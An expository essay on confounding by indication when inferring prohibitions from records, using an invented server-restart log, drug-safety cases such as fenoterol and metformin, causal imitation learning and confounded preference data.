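Restarted servers had an outage rate 49.5 points higher than the others, and this difference has two parts. The first is the effect of restarting them, which is 50% − 90%, or −40 points. The second is the difference in risk before anyone acted, which is 90% − 0.5%, or +89.5 points. Restarting therefore appears to multiply the risk by a hundred when it in fact nearly halves it. An agent that learned from this log not to restart servers would cause 40 extra outages in every 10,000 sessions.

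Hammad and colleagues point out that doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so insulin can seem to cause the attacks. In another of their examples, doctors tend to give COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that are easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs, to patients at risk of stomach bleeding. The COX-2 inhibitors can then appear to cause bleeding, while the older drugs look safer than they are because the vulnerable patients no longer take them.

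Any widely obeyed prohibition can make the alternative look dangerous, because people choose the alternative in the dangerous cases. If engineers never force a restart on a loaded server, but wait for its work to finish instead, the difficult cases will be ones where they waited, and waiting may look like the riskier choice.

A written rule can also make the same act look more or less dangerous. Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, quote research by Filion and colleagues on an inhaler that combines fluticasone and salmeterol. After a drug plan restricted the inhaler, it went mainly to sicker patients. People who started it under the restriction went to hospital with breathing problems at 1.41 times the rate of people who had started it earlier. When Filion and colleagues adjusted for the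 patients' recorded characteristics, the ratio fell to 0.78. Both groups took the same drug, so neither ratio measures the drug's effect. Filion and colleagues concluded that this adjustment was not enough to undo the effect of the rule.

Confounding is usually weaker for harms that nobody foresaw. Stürmer gives the example of beta-agonists, inhaled drugs that relax the airways in asthma. Their effect on asthma deaths is hard to study, because the severity of a patient's asthma affects both how much of the drug they use and whether they die of asthma. Their effect on heart rhythm may be easier to study, because doctors do not prescribe them with heart rhythm in mind, although some patients are at risk of both outcomes. Similarly, parents who put babies to sleep on their fronts did not choose the position according to the baby's risk of sudden death, which probably made the harm easier to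 detect once someone compared the outcomes. Confounding is stronger for most prohibitions, since people avoid the act because they expect the harm.

### Fenoterol and asthma deaths

A dispute over the beta-agonist fenoterol shows how hard it can be to tell a dangerous act from one done in dangerous situations. Pearce, Beasley and colleagues (1995) report in *End of the New Zealand asthma mortality epidemic* that asthma deaths in New Zealand began to climb when fenoterol arrived in 1976, and that the country had the world's highest asthma death rate for more than a decade. In 1989 Crane and colleagues, a group that included Pearce and Beasley, reported in *The Lancet* that patients who died of asthma were more likely to have been prescribed fenoterol than similar patients who survived. Critics replied that doctors gave fenoterol to the patients with the worst asthma. The argument lasted a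 year and, according to The Epidemiology Monitor, drew in the journal, the manufacturer Boehringer Ingelheim and the health department.

More studies of the same kind could not settle the question. Elwood reviewed the first two from New Zealand and found their results generally consistent, but a shared bias would also make them consistent. A later study compared 112 people who died between 1981 and 1987, and who had been in hospital with asthma in the year before their death, with living patients who had a similar history. The odds of a fenoterol prescription were 2.1 times as high among those who died.

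The New Zealand researchers then looked separately at patients with signs of severe asthma. If severity explained the association, the association should have weakened in this group, but it grew stronger. For salmeterol, a longer-acting drug, it weakened. Patients prescribed salmeterol had 2.3 times the risk of a near-fatal attack, but among patients with a recent hospital admission, the ratio was only 1.4 (interval 0.5 to 4.1). The second figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that much of salmeterol's apparent danger came from the severity of asthma in the patients who received it.

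Ernst, Habbick and colleagues (1993), in *Is the association between inhaled beta-agonist use and life-threatening asthma*, tried to collect the missing context. They had already found an association in the prescription records of 12,301 patients in Saskatchewan, Canada. They then asked doctors about earlier attacks in the 129 patients who had died or nearly died and in 655 comparison patients. Patients who had once lost consciousness or had a seizure during an attack had ten times the odds of a fatal or near-fatal one. Yet adjusting for such signs hardly changed the association. Each inhaler of fenoterol still multiplied the odds by 2.5, and each inhaler of albuterol, a more common beta-agonist, by 2.0.

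There are reasons to doubt that this result rules out severity of asthma as an explanation. Doctors returned usable questionnaires for only about 70% of the patients. *A cohort analysis of excess mortality in asthma* counted only 46 asthma deaths in the whole group, which makes it hard to compare equally ill patients. The albuterol figure is also suspicious. Pearce and colleagues point out that total sales of inhaled beta-agonists rose slightly in 1989–90, just as the New Zealand epidemic ended, so the whole class of drugs was probably not to blame. If albuterol was fairly safe, some of its association with death must reflect differences between patients that the questionnaires missed, and the same would be true of fenoterol.

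The most persuasive evidence came from a change in medical practice after the 1989 study, when New Zealand's health department issued warnings and restricted fenoterol. Asthma deaths fell by half and stayed low for the next three years. Pearce and colleagues, who were defending their own earlier finding, admit that many things can affect such trends, but they found no other explanation that fitted the timing. Stürmer's answer to whether confounding explained the original association is "Maybe, but not entirely!" However, *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack*, from Japan, still described opinion as divided.

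In a log of prescriptions and outcomes, fenoterol and insulin would both look harmful, because bad outcomes are more common among people who take either drug. Fenoterol probably caused many deaths, whereas advanced diabetes may explain the heart attacks of people on insulin. Comparing each drug with another that doctors prescribe for the same purpose can help distinguish the two cases.

### When copying works although the expert saw more

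An agent could copy what people did without judging outcomes. If it copied the original restart log, it would force a restart in about 1% of sessions. But the agent cannot tell which servers someone has drained, so about four fifths of its restarts would be on loaded servers. Over 10,000 sessions, its 102 restarts would cause about 49 outages, compared with 2 from the engineers' restarts.

Research on causal imitation learning asks when copying does work even though the expert saw more than the learner. The answer depends on a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. A backdoor path runs from the act to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the act. In the restart example there is one such path:

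forced restart ← draining → traffic → outage

A recorded variable blocks this path if holding it fixed removes the association that the path creates. For a single act, copying succeeds if the recorded situation x blocks every backdoor path. The copier then takes each act as often as the experts did in that situation, and its average outcome is

Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) E[Y(a) | x] = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) E[Y | a, x] = E[Y]

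The first equality holds because no backdoor path remains open, and E[Y] is the experts' average. Kumor and colleagues published the version for a series of acts in 2021, and Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each act must either have no influence on the outcome or have all its backdoor paths blocked, assuming the copier also chooses the later acts.

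The learner therefore does not need to know everything the expert knew. If the engineers forced restarts when they were in a hurry, and their hurry affected the server in no other way, copying would work without a record of their hurry. Copying would also work if the log recorded traffic but not draining, because draining affects outages only by changing the traffic. It fails if the log records neither. The diagram has to come from knowledge of how servers work, because nobody can tell from the log whether an unrecorded variable exists.

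Ruan and colleagues illustrate the problem with drones that film motorway traffic from above but do not record the horns that drivers react to. In their simplified example, a driver who hears the horn always makes the right choice, while a learner that sees only speeds and positions is right half the time. Inferring the driver's goals does not help, because the driver never made a mistake. Every recorded act in every recorded situation had the best possible outcome, so the learner concludes that its choice of act makes no difference. A learner could miss a prohibition in records of flawless work for the same reason.

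When hidden context can affect both the outcome and the next situation, no method can guarantee that an agent will match the experts if it learns only from their demonstrations. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* by assuming that every act people did not take would have had the worst possible outcome. Under that assumption, an agent that never forced a restart in the restart log example could have outages in up to 2.01% of sessions, compared with 1.01% for the engineers. Any other policy that ignores draining could do even worse. The agent that never forces a restart may do as well as the engineers, but the log cannot rule out the worst case.

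Ruan and colleagues also give algorithms for two easier settings, in which hidden context affects either the rewards or how situations follow one another, but not both. Both algorithms look for a policy that would match the experts even in the worst case consistent with the data. Such a policy may not exist, and for a one-step decision with confounded rewards, such as the restart, it never does.

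Another approach uses instruments, factors that shift people's choices but have no other connection with the outcome, like the random assignment of judges in the bail example. *A Unifying Framework for Causal Imitation Learning with Hidden Confounders* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the earlier part of each demonstration as an instrument. A gust of wind may disturb both an aircraft's path and the pilot's response, but it cannot have affected what happened before it began. This method helps with disturbances that pass quickly, but it would not reveal that a server was drained if nothing earlier in the session depended on that.

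### Raters who write their own prompts

Confounding also affects data in which people state directly what they approve of. Developers train language models on such data partly to teach them what to refuse. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and usually picks the response they think is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and responses as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. If raters write their own prompts, their aims influence both the treatment and the outcome, just as draining influenced both the restarts and the outages.

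HH-RLHF, a public dataset of this kind, has two parts. In one, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, and the dataset labels the other response as preferred. Raters therefore never judged responses to everyday requests for harmfulness, so a developer cannot learn from the data whether a prohibition extends to such requests.

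Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset to which other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations. They built training sets of 30,000 examples and varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data). They then trained three models to predict the preferred response. The base model received the rater's aim as an extra input. The multihead model first summarised the text in the same way for all raters, then made a separate prediction for each aim. The adversarial model also tried to remove from that summary anything that would reveal the rater's aim, since this would mostly be information about the type of prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on new examples, where guessing would score 50%:

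| Prompts matching the aim in training | Test examples | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mismatched | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 90% | Mismatched | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | Mismatched | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 50% | Matched | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 100% | Matched | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As confounding increased, the models got better at predicting matched examples and worse at mismatched ones. A developer who tested on data collected in the usual way would see only the improvement. The adversarial design helped when some mismatched examples remained in the training data, but when none remained, it did slightly worse than the base model. All the models were small networks built on top of Llama-3-8B, and even the best scored below 70%, so stronger models might do better throughout. The labels for mismatched examples were artificial, and real raters might have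 chosen differently.

### Whether richer logs and larger models would help

A larger model trained on the same log would not correct the error. In the restart example, the best prediction the recorded fields allow is that outages follow about 2% of forced restarts, and a larger model would only estimate that rate more precisely.

A log that included every command can help, because the command that drained the server would appear a few lines before the restart, and a capable model could learn to look for it. But the record of draining has to be very reliable. Suppose the log had a draining field that was 90% accurate, with errors unrelated to what the engineers did. It would mark 2,600 servers as drained, of which 800 were still carrying traffic. An agent that forced restarts on all 2,600 would cause outages 19% of the time. Because the engineers knew which servers were really drained, the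 logged outage rate for the marked servers would still be about 1%. If the field were 99% accurate, the agent's outage rate would fall to 3.3%.

Medical records often lack the detail needed to judge a decision, even though people keep them partly to explain their decisions. Langan and colleagues warn that clinical records may omit the reason for giving or withholding a drug, or keep it in free text that researchers cannot access. A language model with access to that text could read it, but could not recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

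The missing fact may also seem unrelated to the decision. Langan and colleagues quote an analysis by Suissa in which inhaled steroids appeared to cut deaths by 40%. The data covered prescriptions outside hospital, but 806 of the patients who died had spent part of their last 30 days in hospital, where they could not collect these prescriptions, and 190 of them had been there for the whole period. The analysis counted these patients as not using the drug, which made it look protective.

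As with the field for draining, recording the context may only expose a gap in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave all three models the rater's aim during training, but the models still failed when no rater had judged the other type of prompt.

A second experiment tested the effect of making the informative cases rare instead of absent. Each response had a score for truthfulness and a score for following instructions, and a weighted sum of the two determined which response was preferred. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, a model correctly predicted 64.5% of choices between a more truthful response and one that followed instructions better. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicted only 57.8% correctly, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. More data would help here, because in some pairs the more truthful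 response is still the one that follows instructions less well.

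## Comparing an act with the one people chose instead

In the Saskatchewan records, each inhaler of fenoterol multiplied the odds of a fatal or near-fatal asthma attack by 2.5, and each inhaler of albuterol multiplied them by 2.0. Doctors prescribe both drugs for asthma, so if severe asthma inflates one figure, it should inflate the other by a similar amount. Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 cancels this shared inflation and leaves 1.25, a rough estimate of how much more dangerous an inhaler of fenoterol was than one of albuterol. If albuterol also does some harm, fenoterol's full effect is larger than 1.25.

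Albuterol serves here as an active comparator, an act that people take for the same purpose as the one being studied. The analyst compares the studied act with it rather than with doing nothing. *The Active Comparator, New User Study Design in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Lund, Richardson and Stürmer, 2015) traces the idea partly to studies of industrial workers. People with jobs are healthier on average than people without, so researchers who suspected a workplace hazard learned to compare workers with other workers. In 1987 Kramer and colleagues argued that studies of a drug's risks should likewise compare it with another option for patients with the same complaint.

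### Why users of two drugs are more alike

People who do not take a drug are a mixed group. Some don't have the illness, some have it too mildly to need treatment, and some are so frail that their doctors have stopped preventive treatment. Comparing them with people who take the drug can therefore produce large errors. Lund and colleagues cite several studies of flu vaccination in which vaccinated older people seemed to have about half the risk of dying from any cause, an implausibly large benefit from a vaccine against one disease.

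They also describe a study of statins and deaths within a year among people aged 65 and over. The estimated effect of statins changed a great deal when the researchers compared new statin users with new users of glaucoma drugs instead of with non-users. Glaucoma drugs have nothing to do with cholesterol, but people who start either treatment have seen a doctor and are willing to take medicine to prevent a future problem.

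The gain is easy to see in the formula that separated the effect of a restart from the risk that was there before. With another act b in place of doing nothing, it becomes

E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = b] = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | A = a] + (E[Y(b) | A = a] − E[Y(b) | A = b])

The first term on the right is the effect of taking a instead of b on the people who took a. The bracketed term is the bias, which is the difference in how the two groups would have fared if everyone had taken b. A good comparator makes this bias small. For the servers that were about to fail, the corresponding term was 89.5 percentage points because the analyst compared them with healthy servers.

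Comparing an act with the one people chose instead can account for why they acted, even if nobody recorded their reasons. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) explains that anyone who received either of two drugs for the same complaint presumably had that complaint, so choosing users of the two drugs selects the right patients without a recorded diagnosis. The analyst still has to assume that unrecorded circumstances do not affect which of the two treatments a patient gets. This is narrower than assuming there is no hidden context at all, because those circumstances may still affect whether the patient gets treatment.

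### Choosing the comparator

Lund and colleagues judge a comparison mainly by how easily one treatment could substitute for the other. If doctors would readily swap the two, they are unlikely to have a hidden reason to prefer one. Analysts can find candidates in treatment guidelines, and the records can help them choose. They compare the age, sex, other illnesses and other medicines of the people who start each drug. If none of these strongly predicts which drug a patient gets, unrecorded traits plausibly don't either, although doctors might still be choosing based on something the records lack.

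Stürmer and colleagues used this approach to study whether insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin, causes cancer. They compared people starting glargine with people starting NPH, the second most prescribed long-acting insulin, and left out existing users so that those who had already tolerated a drug would not distort the result. Obesity could affect both the treatment and the risk of cancer, and it is poorly measured in insurance records. But in two other groups of patients whose weight was on record, body mass index was almost identical among people starting the two insulins. The researchers found no sign of an increased risk of cancer, but few patients stayed on their first insulin for more than two years, so they could not examine longer use.

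Sometimes no substitute exists. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) describes a fallback called an inactive comparator, a drug that neither affects the outcome nor treats a condition that does. The glaucoma drugs in the statin study were roughly this kind of comparator. An inactive comparator can account for differences in frailty and in how often people see a doctor, but may leave bias from the illness itself. The paper also warns that even two drugs for the same illness may not be interchangeable if doctors reserve the newer one for sicker or healthier patients.

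### A rule borrowed from another drug

Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. For decades its labels prohibited its use in people with poor kidney function, largely because of a related drug, phenformin, which left the US market in the late 1970s after patients developed lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. *Metformin* (Di Mauro, Filippello and colleagues, 2022) gives rates of 40 to 60 cases a year per 100,000 patients on phenformin, compared with 2.4 to 9 on metformin. Fear of lactic acidosis with metformin was still reasonable, because the kidneys clear the drug and it could accumulate if they fail.

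Many doctors prescribed metformin to patients for whom the label ruled it out. *Lactic acidosis incidence with metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Alvarez, Halm and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of patients on the drug had such a condition. The records therefore include outcomes for these patients on metformin, which would be missing if every doctor had followed the label.

Some of the evidence came from prescriptions that followed the American rule, because the rule relied on a crude measure of kidney function. It barred men whose blood contained at least 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and women with at least 1.4. Doctors now prefer the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is calculated from creatinine, age and sex. It estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute, for a standard body size. A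 value of 90 or more is normal, and one below 30 means severe kidney disease. By one standard formula, a woman of 80 with a creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of about 39, while a man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.5 has one of about 53. The old rule allowed the woman to take metformin but not the man, although his kidneys were working better.

### Who was compared with whom

*Acute kidney injury, plasma lactate concentrations and lactic acidosis in metformin users* compares two studies of British patient records that reached opposite conclusions. Eppenga and colleagues (2014) compared 223,968 metformin users with 34,571 people with diabetes who had never taken it. Users with reduced kidney function (eGFR below 60) developed lactic acidosis or high lactate at 6.37 times the rate of people who had never taken the drug. The second study looked only at metformin users. It found 35 cases of lactic acidosis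 among 77,601 people, and no difference between those with good and poor kidney function.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of metformin. Lazarus, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Metformin Use With Risk of Lactic Acidosis*, point out that more than 70% of the never-users in the first study had an eGFR above 60 or no known value. The study therefore largely compared metformin users who had poor kidney function with non-users who didn't. Poor kidney function is dangerous even without metformin. In Japan, Chang, Sakaguchi and Dolin (2016), in *Epidemiology of lactic acidosis in type 2 diabetes patients with metformin*, found that diabetes patients with kidney disease were seven times as likely to develop lactic acidosis as those without it. The second British study included only patients on metformin, so it could not show the drug's effect at any level of kidney function.

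Lazarus and colleagues instead compared patients within the same band of eGFR. They followed 75,413 people with diabetes in a Pennsylvania health system for a median of 5.7 years, and moved patients to a new band when a test showed their kidney function had changed. They first compared time on metformin with time off it. They then compared 12,690 people starting either metformin or a sulfonylurea, an older type of diabetes pill. They repeated this second comparison in an insurance database with 67,578 people starting metformin and 14,439 starting a sulfonylurea.

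Alvarez and colleagues studied 320,882 US military veterans with diabetes and kidney disease. They matched 2,662 patients who had developed lactic acidosis with up to ten similar patients each who had not, and compared recent use of metformin with use of other diabetes drugs. The table gives the hazard ratios from both papers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| eGFR | Share of time on metformin, Pennsylvania | Against no metformin, Pennsylvania | Against sulfonylureas, Pennsylvania | Against sulfonylureas, insurance database | Against other diabetes drugs, veterans |
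|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–59 | 34% | 1.16 (0.95–1.41) | 1.03 (0.60–1.77) | 0.83 (0.42–1.62) | 3.09 (2.19–4.35) |
| 30–44 | 18% | 1.09 (0.83–1.44) | 0.77 (0.29–2.05) | 0.86 (0.37–2.01) | 3.34 (1.95–5.72) |
| Below 30 | 5% | 2.07 (1.33–3.22) | 10.03 (1.04–96.93) | 1.83 (0.57–5.88) | 7.87 (3.51–17.61) |

Above 60, where patients spent about 44% of the time on metformin, neither paper found a clear increase in risk. Below 30, every estimate is above 1, but the two comparisons with sulfonylureas include only three and four cases among metformin users, so their intervals are wide.

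The real disagreement is over eGFRs from 30 to 59, possibly because the two papers counted different things. Lazarus and colleagues used a diagnostic code that covers most kinds of acidosis, and recorded about 500 cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Chang and colleagues required a lactate test and treatment to confirm each case, and found about 6. If only a tenth of the Pennsylvania cases were lactic acidosis, a drug that tripled the risk of lactic acidosis would raise the total by only 20%. The Pennsylvania interval for an eGFR of 30 to 44 easily includes such an increase.

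Testing habits may have inflated the veterans' figures too. Alvarez and colleagues also counted anyone in hospital with a high lactate reading, and a doctor who has read the label's warning may be quicker to order that test for a patient with kidney disease who takes metformin. They also fixed each patient's kidney stage at entry and followed patients for 4.2 years on average, so the kidney function of some in the 45–59 group had probably become much worse by the time they fell ill. The analysis adjusted for later eGFR, which should remove part of this problem. Di Mauro and colleagues describe another study of veterans with reduced kidney function, which compared 24,542 metformin users with 24,662 sulfonylurea users and found no significant difference in hospital admissions for lactic acidosis. Study design seems to matter at least as much as which patients are studied.

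### The narrower rule of 2016

In April 2016, before either of the larger papers came out, the US Food and Drug Administration replaced the creatinine limits with eGFR limits (FDA, 2016). The new label forbids metformin below 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient's eGFR falls below 45 while taking the drug, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. The agency noted that doctors had often prescribed metformin to people with mild to moderate kidney disease despite the old label. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that about a million Americans became eligible.

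EMA's *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016) announced a similar change in Europe. Patients with a glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 30 to 59 ml/min could now take metformin, with lower doses and regular kidney tests, but the ban remained below 30. The agency also asked manufacturers to watch for further cases of lactic acidosis, which would provide evidence about the effects of relaxing the rule.

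Experiments contributed little to this decision. Lazarus and colleagues mention only one trial that randomly assigned people with moderate kidney disease to stop or continue metformin. None of its 393 participants developed lactic acidosis. If about half of them continued, their risk could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. That bound is too loose to help much, because lactic acidosis occurred only about twice per 1,000 person-years among the veterans.

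Keeping the old rule would also have had a drawback. *Metformin as a Disease-Modifying Agent in Autosomal Dominant Polycystic Kidney Disease* cites three cohorts in which metformin users with moderate kidney disease died less often than others, though two of the cohorts showed this only at an eGFR of 45 to 59. Patients with severe disease showed no such benefit.

The ban on metformin below an eGFR of 30 is still in place. *Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice*, a 2025 guideline, tells doctors to stop the drug below 30 and reduce the dose below 45. Even this more precise rule leaves some cases unclear, because several formulas for eGFR are in use and two of them can put the same patient on opposite sides of the cutoff. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* notes that the FDA does not say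 which formula to use.

### Did the doctors who broke the rule choose safer patients?

A doctor may ignore a warning because the particular patient looks strong enough, a possibility Lazarus and colleagues raise themselves. This would be confounding by contraindication, as with the hand surgeon who used adrenaline only in fingers that had passed a blood-flow test.

The patients who got metformin seem to have been healthier in ways that the records show, both in Pennsylvania and among the veterans. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients raised the Pennsylvania hazard ratio from 1.71 to 2.07 below an eGFR of 30, and from 0.95 to 1.09 between 30 and 44. The shift was larger among the veterans. Those who were on metformin when the study began had slightly fewer cases than the rest, 1.81 against 2.07 per 1,000 person-years, but after adjustment for 31 characteristics, recent use was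 associated with about twice the hazard. The patients who got metformin may also have been healthier in ways that the records omit. If, even after adjustment, those with an eGFR of 30 to 44 had an underlying risk 30% lower than the patients they were compared with, the true hazard ratio would be 1.09/0.7, or about 1.6.

Lazarus and colleagues reply that their results held up when they matched patients on recorded traits and when they compared metformin with sulfonylureas. Matching on recorded traits doesn't rule out differences in unrecorded ones. The comparison with sulfonylureas is better evidence, but it is weakest for the patients to whom the rule against metformin applied most strongly. Either drug is an ordinary choice for a patient with healthy kidneys, but for a patient with an eGFR of 25 only the sulfonylurea is, and whoever prescribed metformin probably had a reason to make an exception.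 A prohibition therefore makes such comparisons less reliable, because it gives people a reason to choose between two acts that would otherwise be interchangeable.

For this reason, some violations are more informative than others. A doctor who prescribed metformin without seeing the latest kidney test cannot have chosen the patient based on its result. Such lapses are closer to a random experiment than deliberate exceptions are, unless careless doctors also give worse care in general. Patients who received metformin because the creatinine limits failed to exclude them are informative for a similar reason.

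The selection of safer patients also matters more when software prescribes metformin than when doctors do. If doctors continue to withhold metformin from patients who worry them, the observed risk is a fair guide to the risk under the relaxed rule. A program that gave metformin to everyone with an eGFR above 30 would also treat the patients doctors had left out.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed harms

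Antibiotics have supplied a test of how much active comparators help when the right answers are known. The test used the self-controlled case series, a design that includes only people who had the outcome. It compares how often the outcome occurred shortly after a prescription with how often it occurred at other times in the same person's life. Anything constant about the person cancels out, but temporary conditions do not. An infection, for instance, may lead to both an antibiotic and a complication. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the drug's rate ratio by that of a comparator:

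RR(a against b) = RR(a) / RR(b)

*Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* (Schultze, Brown and colleagues, 2024) applied this to fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, and uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. In the first month after a prescription, the rate ratio was 1.13 for fluoroquinolones and 1.16 for cephalosporins, which treat similar infections. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.97, so the infections probably explain the small apparent risk.

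The other example from Schultze and colleagues shows how a comparator can mislead. Patients on thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs, had 1.50 times their usual rate of fractures. Patients on sulfonylureas had 0.70 times theirs. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 2.14, but part of that figure may come from a protective effect of the sulfonylureas, or from chance. Schultze and colleagues recommend always reporting both ratios along with the result.

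Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, tested the method on seven antibiotics in US insurance records. They used 104 pairs of a drug and a side effect listed on its label, and 58 pairs with no listed connection. Sensitivity is the share of listed side effects that the method detected, and specificity is the share of unconnected pairs that it correctly cleared. For pairs with enough data, the results were:

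| Records | Comparator | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | None | 73% | 68% |
| Commercial insurance | Amoxicillin | 45% | 84% |
| Commercial insurance | Cefalexin | 43% | 83% |
| Medicare (mostly people over 65) | None | 72% | 62% |
| Medicare | Amoxicillin | 44% | 83% |
| Medicare | Cefalexin | 36% | 86% |

The comparators cut false alarms roughly in half but also hid many real side effects. Coste and colleagues found raised rates after the comparator drugs for 73% of the outcomes. Dividing by a raised rate shrinks the result, whether the rate is raised by an infection that both drugs treat or by a side effect that both share. The division also adds the comparator's statistical noise. Sensitivity did not fall where the comparator had no link with the outcome and there was plenty of data. Some of the missed side effects may not be real, though, since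 drug labels list suspected harms as well as proven ones.

Suppose a company screened 1,000 kinds of act, 100 of them harmful, with a method as accurate as the one in the commercial records. Without a comparator, it would flag 73 harmful acts and 288 harmless ones. With the accuracy found when amoxicillin was the comparator, it would flag 45 harmful acts and 144 harmless ones. Most of the flagged acts would be harmless in both cases, so neither list could serve as a set of prohibitions. Coste and colleagues conclude that active comparators are more useful for testing a particular suspicion than for searching through many drugs. This suggests looking for possible prohibitions with a wide search that uses no comparators, then carefully testing each suspected act against a comparator chosen for that act and that harm.

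### A proposal for the restart log

No published study appears to have used active comparators to infer constraints for software, so this is a proposal, again with invented numbers. A natural comparator for a forced restart is a rolling restart, in which engineers take machines out of service one at a time and let each finish its running work before rebooting it. The analyst would compare the two only in sessions where engineers were dealing with the same fault, such as a memory leak.

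In the log where engineers forced a restart only on servers that were about to fail, outages followed 50 of the 100 forced restarts, compared with 0.5% of the other sessions. Suppose 60 of those other sessions were rolling restarts for the same fault, and 24 of them (40%) had outages. Compared with these rolling restarts, the apparent harm of forcing a restart is 10 percentage points instead of 49.5. Some of the 10 may still be bias, because engineers would force a restart when a server had only minutes left. If rolling restarts on the 100 servers that were forced to restart would have led to 45 outages, the real difference is 5 points and the other 5 come from the servers' condition.

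The inferred prohibition changes too, from "never force a restart" to "do not force a restart when there is time for a rolling one".

The same comparison fails on the original log, where engineers forced 100 restarts on drained servers and 2 on loaded ones. Suppose they also did 300 rolling restarts for the same fault, all on loaded servers, and 9 of these, or 3%, ended in an outage. Only 2% of forced restarts ended in an outage, so they look slightly safer than rolling ones, although on a loaded server they are 20 times as dangerous. The comparison removes bias from whatever made the engineers restart a server, but they chose the kind of restart based on whether the server was drained, and that bias remains.

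If the log did record traffic, the analyst could compare the 2 forced restarts with the 300 rolling ones. Two is a very small sample, but the harm is large. Suppose one of the 2 had caused an outage. If both kinds of restart were equally risky, a result at least that bad would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. Two violations can therefore justify a strong suspicion, but they are hardly enough to measure the difference in risk.

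To make such comparisons possible, the log would need to contain:

- the fault, as the engineer understood it before acting;
- the traffic on the server, and how long it seemed likely to last;
- whether both kinds of restart were possible, since a rolling restart needs spare machines;
- which restart the engineer tried first, because a rolling restart that stalls may end as a forced one;
- outages over the same period after either choice;
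- whether the engineer knew of any rule against forced restarts and, if so, why they made an exception.

Even with these fields, the analyst should check whether anything on record strongly predicts the choice of restart. The insulin study suggests also checking for circumstances that the log leaves out. The company could ask engineers about a sample of recent sessions of each kind and see whether the servers differed.

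### A verdict relative to something else

An active comparator shows only whether one act is worse than another. *Comparative effectiveness research for the clinician researcher* warns that the comparison treatment may itself be harmful or useless, unless earlier research has shown that it works better than a placebo. If forced and rolling restarts both caused outages 40% of the time, the difference between them would be zero, and an agent that relied on that difference would consider both acceptable. Likewise, the hazard ratios against sulfonylureas do not show how either drug compares with no drug.

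One remedy is to choose a comparator that should have no effect on the harm in question. *Matching with time‐dependent treatments* notes that this involves compromises, because treatments that don't affect the outcome often go to a different sort of patient, and those given to similar patients often do affect it. Knowing only which of two acts is more harmful may be enough for an agent that must restart a failing server and has to choose how, but not for one that could also leave the server alone or call an engineer.

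The design also needs people who did the prohibited act. In Pennsylvania, patients with an eGFR below 30 spent 548 person-years on metformin and 9,827 off it, and the case for keeping the ban in that range depends heavily on 22 cases of acidosis during the 548 person-years on the drug. If everyone had obeyed the ban, there would have been no such cases to count, because the comparison group only shows outcomes for the alternative. When nobody breaks a prohibition, researchers have to test the act under controlled conditions, as they eventually did with beta-blockers in heart failure.

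## Stating the experiment that the log is to stand in for

A well-chosen comparator helps little if the analyst starts counting harm at the wrong moment. Analysts made this mistake with hormone therapy, which uses pills containing oestrogen, alone or with progestin, to relieve the symptoms of menopause. Studies that followed women over time suggested that the pills also protected the heart. As *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts, a 1998 analysis that pooled these studies found that women on the combined pills had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease (interval 0.53 to 0.84). By then hormone therapy was the most commonly prescribed drug treatment in the United States.

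The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined pills in a randomised trial of 16,608 women (*Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*). Women assigned to the pills developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women on a placebo (interval 1.02 to 1.63). The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks outweighed the benefits (*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, 2026). A system that had learned from the earlier studies would have had no reason to forbid the pills to a woman worried about her heart, and might have recommended them.

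One cause of the error was that many of the women had already been taking the pills for months or years when researchers began to follow them. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting never entered the study as a healthy user. Prevalent-user bias is the error that comes from including people who started an act earlier and have so far come to no harm. *Pharmacoepidemiology for nephrologists (part 2)* (Fu, van Diepen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a trial in which a drug raised the rate of heart attacks by 24%. Ignoring the first two years makes the drug appear to lower the rate, because the patients most vulnerable to it have already dropped out of the treated group.

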